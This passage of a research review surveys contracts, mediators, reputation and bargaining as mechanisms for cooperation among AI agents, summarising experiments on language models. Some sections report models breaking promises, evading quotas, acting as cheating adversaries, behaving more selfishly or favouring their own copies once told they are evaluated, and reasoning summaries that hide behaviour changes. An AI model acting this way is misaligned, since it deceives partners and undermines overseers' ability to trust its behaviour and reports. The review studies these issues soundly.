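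Ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts, without MOCA's two phases, did as well as MOCA in the prisoner's dilemma and Emergency Merge. It did better in the public goods game, where investing everything is easy to learn. It did worse in Cleanup with four or eight agents, where separating the phases helped most. Gifting did much worse than contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

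Emergency Merge shows why transfers matter. Each step of delay carries a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and only 1 for a car, so welfare is highest when the cars make way. But the cars lose by doing so, and they would not agree to it without being paid.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also trains agents with contracts and proves that its basic method converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When learning is only approximate, the paper adds small extra payments to discourage agents from deviating.

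### Promises that need no consent

A common argument in economics, usually credited to Ronald Coase, is that agents who can bargain freely will pay each other until they reach an efficient outcome. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that this can fail when each player can bind itself to make payments without anyone else's agreement, even if everyone has full information, contracts cost nothing and enforcement is perfect. In some games that already have an efficient equilibrium, allowing such promises leaves only inefficient equilibria.

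Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with an uneven version of Chicken:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Total welfare is highest, at 3, when only the first driver swerves. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if that happens. Swerving while the other goes straight would then leave the first driver with −19, which is worse than a crash. The first driver will therefore go straight whatever the other does, and the second driver has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay, but total welfare falls to 2. The drivers could instead have agreed that the first would swerve and the second would pay it 1, for payoffs of (2, 1).

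The first driver's offer works as a threat, and the second driver cannot refuse it. Geffner and colleagues show that a right of refusal can restore efficiency. In another of their games, two players each choose A or B. Both choosing A gives (0, 0) and is the only equilibrium. Both choosing B gives (10, −3), and any mismatch gives each player −2. If the first player promises to pay the second player 1 if both choose B, that outcome becomes an equilibrium, but the second player gets −2 instead of 0. If either player can cancel all the promises before play, the second can hold out for a better offer, such as a promise of 6, which gives (4, 3).

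It is often unrealistic to let one player cancel another's binding promise, so Geffner and colleagues also propose making promises in small steps. In the same game, the first player adds 1 to its promise in each of six rounds, and both players must agree to continue after each round. Because the steps are small, both players choosing A remains an equilibrium throughout, and they return to it if either departs from the plan.

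Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the maximum welfare that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. The procedure can also have less efficient equilibria, which Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem rules out for theirs. A designer may therefore have to choose between a contract stage that guarantees efficiency but favours the proposer and one that permits fairer splits but doesn't guarantee them.

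### Contracts that language models negotiate

The agents in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments only had to choose a number. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, asked language models to negotiate the terms themselves. Their test, CT-Bench, is a game for two players, Red and Blue, who both start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a tile uses up a chip of that tile's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal tiles. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, while one that doesn't gets nothing. If both take a shortest route, their scores add up to 140.

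In the main version, the players cannot swap chips directly. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's future moves, and they can break those promises. This creates a hold-up problem, in which one side gives something up first and then depends on the other to deliver. Suppose both tiles next to the goal are red. Once Blue has helped Red across the board, Red can finish alone and has no reason to pay for Blue's last step onto a red tile. If Blue expects this, it may not help Red at all.

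Before play, the models had up to eight turns to negotiate one of three forms of contract:

- **A tile contract in code** lists the tiles that each player will pay for on the other's behalf. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
- **A tile contract in ordinary language** consists of the negotiation itself. Another model reads the conversation and decides whether it covers each move.
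- **A points contract in code** transfers up to 20 points from one player to the other when a player reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two sizes of Qwen 3, each playing against a copy of itself on 80 boards. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones might negotiate better. The table gives averages across models. The inequality measure is 0 when the players score the same and 0.5 when one player gets everything.

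| | Share of maximum joint score | Inequality | Both reach the goal | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 0.18 | 60% | 32% |
| Tile contract in code | 89% | 0.12 | 79% | 29% |
| Tile contract in ordinary language | 75% | 0.21 | 57% | 33% |
| Points contract in code | 78% | 0.17 | 62% | 30% |

The coded tile contract raised joint scores and reduced inequality. Almost all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without contracts. The smaller Qwen model improved from 52% of the maximum to 82%, while Llama 4 Maverick was already at 97% and did not improve.

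Contracts did little to make the models more trustworthy. The smaller Qwen model broke 94% of its informal promises with or without a coded tile contract. The contract helped because the models relied less on such promises, making 38% fewer of them. In a version of the game where players could swap chips immediately, they had less need to trust each other, and the same contract raised the average joint score only from 81% to 84%.

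The contract in ordinary language failed because the models proposed too few further deals under it. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both types of tile contract covered only about 1.3 tiles per player, so the models still had to make further deals. They proposed an average of three per game with a coded contract, but only 1.4 with one in ordinary language, where they often reasoned that the contract already covered their needs. Both players reached the goal in 46% of games with the ordinary-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the coded one. The judging model was not at fault, since it made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves.

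### When one player needs the other more

On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Without a deal, Red would score 70 and Blue 0. If Red pays for one of Blue's tiles, Red scores 65 and Blue 75. Red therefore needs something in return, and Blue gains more than enough to provide it. For example, if Blue transfers 20 points to Red, Red ends with 85 and Blue with 55.

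The models rarely found such deals. Without contracts, no model on any of these boards got both players above what they could have scored alone. With contracts, both players beat that score in only 6% to 10% of games, depending on the form of contract. Coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. About half of these contracts had both players cover the same number of tiles, even though Red was in the stronger position.

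Points contracts were much less equal. In 39% of cases on these boards (74% for the Qwen models), only one player was promised any points. Red did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, averaging a net promise of 7.4 points. When GPT-4.1 played Red, it negotiated a net 12.9 points if it could see Blue's position, chips and best route, compared with 5.1 if it could not. Red also made the opening offer in every negotiation, and it secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards where neither player had the advantage.

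These results differ from the theory, in which the proposer takes the whole gain. The coded tile contracts mostly favoured the weaker player, and many negotiations left possible gains unused. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a model may settle for an even split because it would otherwise have to think about a contract and the new route it opens at the same time. Except for GPT-4.1, each model played each board only once with each type of contract, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

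### Enforcement and commitment without transfers

A contract works only if something makes the agents honour it. Christoffersen and colleagues' environment enforced contracts automatically, but a designer may be unable to enforce them on agents that other companies own.

Ng and Shen tested contracts that could be broken. In their simulated market, 18 language-model traders could sign delivery contracts, and a trader that failed to deliver paid a penalty of twice the value of one unit of goods. The traders completed 2,717 trades over 200 rounds, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They broke 21% of the contracts that came due, and they rejected many other proposals or let them expire. Traders saw the penalty as a risk, and honest ones gained little from a rule against something they weren't going to do. The honest traders' total utility was about 7% lower than with communication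 alone. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) likewise reports that mechanisms meant to keep cooperation robust can undermine it.

Zhu and colleagues use voluntary commitments instead of payments, so nobody has to alter the agents' rewards. During training, each agent takes into account how its proposal will affect the others' willingness to commit. It can do this by estimating their strategies from their behaviour, without access to their internal workings.

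These commitments work only if every agent gains from the plan itself, and the cars in Emergency Merge would not gain from making way.

### What a contract cannot see

Contracts also fail when their terms cannot cover everything that matters. Suppose agents in the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate with low effort, which costs them 1 and gives the other agent 2, or with high effort, which costs them 2 and gives the other agent 4. If both choose high effort, each gets 3. If a contract's terms can depend only on whether an agent cooperated, it can fine defectors 1.5, but it cannot reward high effort over low. Each agent saves 1 by choosing low effort, so both get 2.

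Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, call this kind of loss a cooperation gap. A mechanism's gap is the highest possible welfare minus the welfare of the best equilibrium that selfish agents can reach, averaged over the circumstances that might arise. Their theorem concerns contracts that cannot distinguish between certain circumstances and so must apply the same rule to all of them. For example, a fishing agreement might have to set the same quota for months when fish breed quickly and months when they breed slowly.

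The theorem states that the gap is above zero for every mechanism if, in some possible circumstances, no outcome with the highest welfare is an equilibrium under that mechanism. This assumption already implies that selfish agents will sometimes miss the best outcome, so the theorem doesn't prove that all real contracts fall short. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not hold when contracts can cover everything, or when they can impose unlimited transfers that depend on the right outcome. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem requires contracts that are close to this ideal, so the two results are compatible. The abstract on the conference page for *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* is also slightly more cautious than the preprint's, claiming that no "common" mechanism can remove the loss rather than no "realistic" one.

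### The case for prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues propose building agents that care about others' payoffs. A prosocial agent in their model maximises

its own payoff + λ × social welfare,

where λ measures how much it cares about the group. In the effort example, moving from low to high effort costs an agent 1 and raises social welfare by 1, so the agent makes the high effort if λ is above 1.

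Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, played prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort. Some models were told to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some received neither instruction. The table shows their average efficiency as a percentage.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0% | 10% | 39% |
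| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts, the selfish models cooperated 82% of the time but often put in low effort, as the theory predicts. When effort was not hidden, the gap between selfish and prosocial models under these contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, which was not statistically significant.

However, the gap is large only when the models are told to be selfish. Models given neither a selfish nor a prosocial instruction did nearly as well as prosocial ones once they could make an agreement, even an unenforced one. The prosocial models' results mainly show that they can follow an instruction to maximise the group's payoff.

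In a second test, where models shared a fishery, the contracts failed because the models wrote them badly. They set quotas well below what the stock could sustain, and when a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. Enforced contracts did not increase the total catch, even when the fish bred at a known, constant rate, which made a good contract possible. Selfish models still tried to exceed the quota in 28% of rounds, but the program stopped them.

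Relying on prosocial agents also has problems. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the models' choices without a contract or an instruction to be prosocial. It was close to zero for four of the five models, and only the older GPT-4o showed clear concern for the other player. Developers would therefore have to add prosociality deliberately. Tewolde points out that this helps only when model providers and users choose to deploy prosocial agents. Users may have good reason not to. Wyse and colleagues observe that someone who gives an agent their bank details would not want it to donate their money freely, even for the greater good.

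Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. In the effort example, if a prosocial agent makes a high effort and its selfish partner makes a low one, the prosocial agent gets 1, the same as under mutual defection, and its partner gets 4. The contract doesn't prevent this, because both agents have cooperated. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for prosociality before working together, but they did not test this.

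## Four cooperation mechanisms tested on language models

A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents cannot control what its visitors' agents care about, but it can set the rules under which they interact. To choose those rules well, it needs to know how the options compare, but most researchers have tested one mechanism at a time, on agents built for that mechanism. Language models allow a direct comparison because the same model can play under any rules that can be described in words. *CoopEval*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same games with the same six models.

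### The games and the players

One of the four games is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. In the public goods game, three players each start with 1 and can put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and all three split it equally, so a player who contributes loses 0.5 and each of the others gains 0.5. Everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller who drops to 4 earns 6. The other seller then does better by naming 3, and the undercutting continues until both name 2.

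In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest with the second, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything instead, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. Keeping everything is always better for the second player, so a first player that sees this does not invest, and each gets 4.

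The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen 3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own total points. They left out the games' names, labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, and let each model answer with probabilities over the actions. Every combination of models met three times, except in the reputation trials. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

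### The rules and their common guarantee

Under repetition, the same players meet every round and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another. Under reputation, players change partners every round. In the simple version, a player sees its new partner's recent games. In the fuller version, it also sees the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, and of those players' own earlier partners.

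For mediators and contracts, the models wrote the rules. Each model proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for the players who delegated to it, depending on how many did. Each also proposed a contract, which set how many points a player would receive from the others, or give to them, for choosing each action. The models then marked every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, and ties were broken at random. Players could still decline to delegate to the winning mediator, and the winning contract took effect only if all players signed it.

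*CoopEval* proves that if an outcome gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game does, then repetition, fuller reputation, mediators and contracts each allow some subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, another round must also be likely enough.

The proofs all rely on a threat to return to the worse equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then both defect forever. If the probability of another round is δ, continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ), while defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. The experiments used δ = 0.8, which makes cooperation worth 10 and defection worth 7.

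The theorem in *CoopEval* does not guarantee cooperation, because defection by everyone is also an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms. A player that expects the others to defect forever, avoid the mediator or refuse the contract gains nothing by acting differently. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem rules out inefficient equilibria, but it assumes a single proposer and no vote. The *CoopEval* theorem also assumes that players see the whole history. For histories that stop after a fixed number of rounds, as in the experiments, *CoopEval* proves only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium.

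### Scores

The researchers scaled average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The table lists the scores for each game.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
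| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money in roughly 80% of cases.

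In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score is the share of players that cooperate. The trust score is harder to interpret. The two players' payoffs add up to 8 if the first doesn't invest and to 20 if it does, even if the second keeps everything. A high score therefore shows that first players invested, but not whether second players treated them fairly.

Contracts have the highest average score mainly because of the public goods game. Repetition is weaker in that game because it has three players, so a player who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts the third player, who did nothing wrong. A contract can penalize the free rider without hurting anyone else. In the trust game, repetition scored highest.

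The ranking of the mechanisms also changes in a stag hunt, where players may mistrust each other but gain nothing by defecting against a partner who cooperates. The researchers ran this game as a check, with each player getting 5 if both hunt together. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with simple reputation. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the mistrust problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because the extra rules confused them.

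### Why reputation did badly

A reputation system works best if everyone reads the record the same way. Suppose agent B has defected on a cooperator, and agent A punishes B by defecting. Agent C then meets A. With simple reputation, C sees that A defected and may punish A. With fuller reputation, C can also see what B had done and excuse A. The theorem's proof uses a rule of this kind, under which agents lose their good standing only by defecting on partners in good standing. The fuller record should therefore support cooperation better, but the models did worse with it in all four dilemmas.

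In the opening round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before any record existed, all but the Gemini models free-rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time. Those defections went on the record, and the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record brought little reward. In their reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions and did not appeal to reciprocity.

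Tewolde, one of the researchers, suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs, but with a record the agent has to infer what the past predicts, and the models had no way to agree on a norm for judging the record.

Longer records may also do harm in themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 54% when the fuller record went back two rounds, 36% at three and 41% at four. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range, using seven families of small open models. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of six games while seeing either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point on average in versions trained only to predict text, about 8 points in versions that developers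 had fine-tuned on demonstrations, and about 11 in versions further trained on preferences or rewards. When partners stay the same, the effect may appear only with long histories, because repetition in *CoopEval* worked about equally well with two, three or four visible rounds.

People also cooperate less when their partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the language models tested did not show the same drop, and several kept cooperating whether or not their partners changed.

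### How good the proposals were

A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma has to defect for a lone delegator, because otherwise the other player can earn 3 by not delegating. The models usually got this right. Delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and about 22% less often in the other two games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts the models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players chose. In the public goods game, 94% did. The trust game was harder, with 83% of Claude's contracts making cooperation stable, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

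Because the players vote on proposals, one sound proposal is often enough. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players then signed the winning contract even more often. Mediation lost points at the last step because GPT-4o and Qwen did not reliably delegate to the mediator. In some cases, GPT-4o recognised the best action but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

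In the public goods game, contracts raised the group's total payoff but were not a Pareto improvement. Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's payoff varied widely across the three repetitions, and the researchers describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" in a population with occasional defectors.

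### What selection does to the population

These averages treat all six models as equally common. In practice, users would probably move to whichever model earned them the most. The researchers simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which types that do better than average become more common. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At every step, its new share is proportional to

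current share × exp(0.1 × average payoff against the current population).

The simulation rescales the shares to add up to 1 and repeats this for 1,000 steps.

In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator against any population. The ratio of defectors to cooperators therefore grows by about 10.5% each step. If the two groups start equal in number, cooperators fall below 1% of the population in 46 steps.

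A mediator reverses this trend. Suppose it defects for an agent whose opponent hasn't delegated. Suppose also that a share x of the population delegates and the rest defect. A delegator earns 2 when it meets another delegator and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + x. An agent that doesn't delegate always earns 1. Delegators therefore become more common, and their advantage grows as they spread.

In the simulations, selection raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 with mediators and from 0.80 to 1.00 with contracts. Without a mechanism, the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The simulations did not include reputation because partners change constantly under that mechanism, so there is no clear payoff for each pairing of models.

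The scores rose in these simulations because models that used the mechanism poorly, such as GPT-4o, became rare, not because any model learned. Early success did not guarantee survival. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen began with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest. The result covers only these six models, so a new model better at exploiting the others could change it.

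### Self-interest or regard for others

The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Under each mechanism, the models' most common reasons for cooperating were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. They almost never cited concern about inequality or a wish to conform to social norms. This suggests that the models cooperated because the rules rewarded it. But the models had been instructed to maximise their own points, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its choices.

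*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) infers models' motives from their choices. In its simulated economy, a model earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between packages that give different amounts to itself and to another model, and Perrault and Wilder tell it in the basic prompt that there is no correct answer. They then vary the circumstances. If a model becomes more generous when future partners will see its choices, some of its generosity is meant to build its reputation. If it is more generous to one partner than to another from whom it has just as much to gain, it seems to care about the first partner for that partner's own sake.

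GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 showed both motives. Each gave more when its choices were public. Sol was also willing to shut down so its "continuation" could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never for its "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, and making its choices public made little difference, which suggests regard for others. It was less protective of a model that supposedly spent its spare credits on video games.

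An agent that valued its partner's points as highly as its own would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without any mechanism, but instructions can override this concern for the partner. When Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in an evaluation scored on the average credits a model obtained, Sol and GLM became much more selfish, and Fable began to favour its own copies. Reading the models' reasoning alone would have revealed only part of this, since some changes in Sol's behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

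A selfish agent may also cooperate because it expects its partner to think as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each was told how similar it was to its partner. If a model believes that its partner will match its cooperation with probability b and otherwise defect, it expects to earn 2b on average by cooperating. Mutual defection earns 1, so cooperation looks better when b is above one half. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, since one player's choice does not cause the other's.

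Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. The models again reasoned mainly about their own payoffs and rarely mentioned social welfare.

Kundu and colleagues also computed similarity from the models' answers to moral dilemmas and personality questions. Players who saw these scores achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, which the researchers rank just above mediation. However, the 72% comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, while the mediation figure is an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation achieved 83% and repetition 77%. Similarity scores are also easy to abuse, because Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the scores came from coin tosses or dice.

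### A market with disruptive agents

Ng and Shen's market, in which contracts left honest traders slightly worse off, is a test in a richer setting. Its 18 traders all ran on DeepSeek-V3. Each could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from every unit it consumed of the other two. A trader that made two units and swapped one for each of the other goods therefore made a net gain of 4. A trader could also accept an offer, take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

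At round 51, Ng and Shen added four programs that always cheated. They added four more at round 101 and eight at round 151, bringing the total to 16 of 34 agents. The table gives the average honest trader's total utility over 200 rounds under each of the eight conditions.

| Condition | What it adds to communication | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral party carries out trades for those who delegate | 1,556 |
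| Network rewiring | Traders can drop partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | An outside monitor warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A trader that fails to deliver pays a penalty | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each trader | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims can pay a fee to bring a case | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | A trader can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

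Mediation's lead grew as cheaters arrived. Honest traders' utility rose from 359 in the first 50 rounds to 407 in the last 50, while with communication alone it fell from 318 to 283. If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, neither could cheat. Traders used the mediator for 58% of trades. They made about a third fewer trades than with communication alone but gained more utility. Sanctions came last because catching a cheater helps everyone but only the punisher bears the burden, so traders left it to others.

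Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* and below the baseline here, partly because "contract" refers to a different mechanism in each. In *CoopEval*'s simple games, one vote settled the terms and the program made every payment. In the market, traders had to negotiate each delivery contract separately and could break it. The baselines also differ. The traders met repeatedly and kept records of their partners in all eight conditions, so even communication alone came with a form of repetition, which left less for contracts to improve.

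Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with adversaries run by a language model, and refined the adversaries' instructions over six versions. The strongest attack reduced honest traders' utility under mediation by 13.3%, to 1,350. Ng and Shen call mediation "bent but not broken" because honest traders' average utility stayed positive in every round.

The phrase overstates the evidence. Ng and Shen's definition of robustness requires a comparison with the baseline under the same attack, but they attacked only mediation. The first version of the attack also raised honest traders' utility by 14%, which they attribute to the extra trading it caused. Because they ran each condition only once, an unexpected gain that large makes it hard to tell how much of the 13.3% loss was due to chance.

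### How far the results carry

Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that toy games with current models cannot provide robust evidence about advanced agents in the real world. One reason is that models have probably read about the classic games in training, and they can recognize a game even when its name is removed. In a transcript that *CoopEval* reproduces, Gemini works through the unlabelled payoffs and writes, "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma." The models did best in that game overall, and the researchers suspect that its familiarity or simplicity helped.

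Tilli also warns that a model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal. Examples include GPT-4o's coin-flipping and the text-prediction models that Liu and colleagues tested. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, the text-prediction models cooperated far more often than the fine-tuned models, but their cooperation rate was about 54% whether the total benefit to others was 1.1 or 2.4 times the cost.

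Results can also depend on the prompt's wording. Perrault and Wilder found that changing the framing or the suggested role can alter behaviour dramatically, and they expect any one set of results to be of limited use for predicting behaviour elsewhere. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two prompts for the same repeated dilemma, one offering a choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect", the other between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness checks before anyone generalises from such results. Some results do survive rewording. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, models still tended to cooperate more than people when colours replaced the usual action names.

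Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. GLM 5.3 mentioned that its situation might be artificial in 19% of ordinary trials, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Even when Perrault and Wilder told GLM that it was in an evaluation, it mentioned this only 46% of the time, so the true rate of suspicion is probably higher than the transcripts show.

The six models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison of all four mechanisms on newer models. Newer models still seem to need a mechanism to cooperate when told to pursue their own score. In the trials by Kundu and colleagues that did not mention similarity, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and the other recent models defected essentially every time. However, the behaviour of Claude Fable 5.1 is a reason not to assume that newer models will be more selfish.

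Tilli would rather measure specific properties across many tasks, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so is to its disadvantage, or how easily others can exploit it. Researchers could then use games to check whether those properties predict how groups of agents behave. Tewolde regards the ranking as a starting point, since it covers only one or two versions of each mechanism, and a different voting procedure or a shared norm for judging reputations might change the order. Tewolde also proposes that each mechanism come with a "mechanism card" stating what infrastructure it needs, what researchers have proved about it, which version they tested and how it failed.

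## Agreeing when several outcomes are efficient

Contracts, mediators and repeated play can make cooperation stable, but they often make several efficient outcomes stable at once, and the agents still have to settle on one. If they disagree about which is best, they face a bargaining problem. Chicken is an example, because each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

Agents that can make binding agreements may still disagree about which outcome to choose. Under folk theorems like the one by Kalai and colleagues, commitment can stabilise any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what it could guarantee itself. In Chicken, each driver can guarantee itself 1 by swerving, so (5, 1), (1, 5), (3, 3) and any lottery among them can all be stable, and the theorems give no reason to choose one over another.

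A driver will compare a proposal with what it expects to get without an agreement. Suppose the proposal is to toss a coin for who dares, which gives each driver 3 on average. A driver that is confident the other will swerve expects 5, so it refuses. If both are that confident, no agreement can satisfy both, because they would need a total payoff of 10 and the highest total in the game is 6. Asking the drivers what they expect may not help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a driver may claim to expect 5 whatever it believes, because the claim signals that it intends to dare and that the other should swerve.

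### Agents with different standards of fairness

Agents can also fail to agree when each is trying to be fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a game in which two people want to attend the same concert:

| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

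Bach gives the highest total payoff, 5. Stravinsky gives the worse-off party the most, 2. A fair coin toss between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The product of these averages, 4.5, is the highest possible, so the coin toss is the Nash bargaining solution if failing to meet is worth 0. Each choice follows from a reasonable principle, but if one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to help the worse-off party, the agents go to different concerts and get nothing. This problem is milder in a symmetric game, because every impartial standard leads to the same fair coin toss.

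Stastny and colleagues trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome looks like cooperation, LOLA agents still cooperated with their new partners. In the repeated concert game, some pairs had learned to choose Bach and others Stravinsky, so newly matched agents often chose different concerts.

A second test used a grid on which two agents collect coins. They can collect one kind only by stepping on it together, which gives the highest total but benefits one agent more. The agent that benefits less can collect another kind alone. Each agent cooperated according to a given standard of fairness and punished a partner that broke it. On a scale where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best result by either standard, two agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. When the first maximised the total and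 the second also cared about inequality, they scored 0.12, since agents in this game sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for defection. With the standards swapped, they scored 0.92, probably because each agent's standard then favoured the other agent.

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is an agent that accepts several standards. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent switches standards at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. When the second agent accepted both standards, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69.

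The drawback is that a flexible agent ends up following whatever standard a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, a first player that would accept either concert gets 2 with a partner that accepts only Stravinsky, when it could have got 4 with a more flexible one. But insisting on Bach against the stubborn partner would earn it nothing. Choosing how flexible to make an agent is therefore much like playing Chicken, because each developer would like its own agent to be the stubborn one, but two stubborn agents do worst.

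### Improving the game without choosing an outcome

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a method that doesn't require the players to agree on an outcome. The players change the game so that every outcome they might have reached becomes better, while the contest between them stays the same. In the paper's setting, each player sends a representative to play for it, and the players jointly give the representatives different goals or fewer actions to choose from.

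The proposal grew out of the idea of surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal also cares about something otherwise unimportant, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent can threaten that instead of what it really values. Oesterheld developed the idea in 2016 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017, according to the group's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

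The argument needs two assumptions about how agents play:

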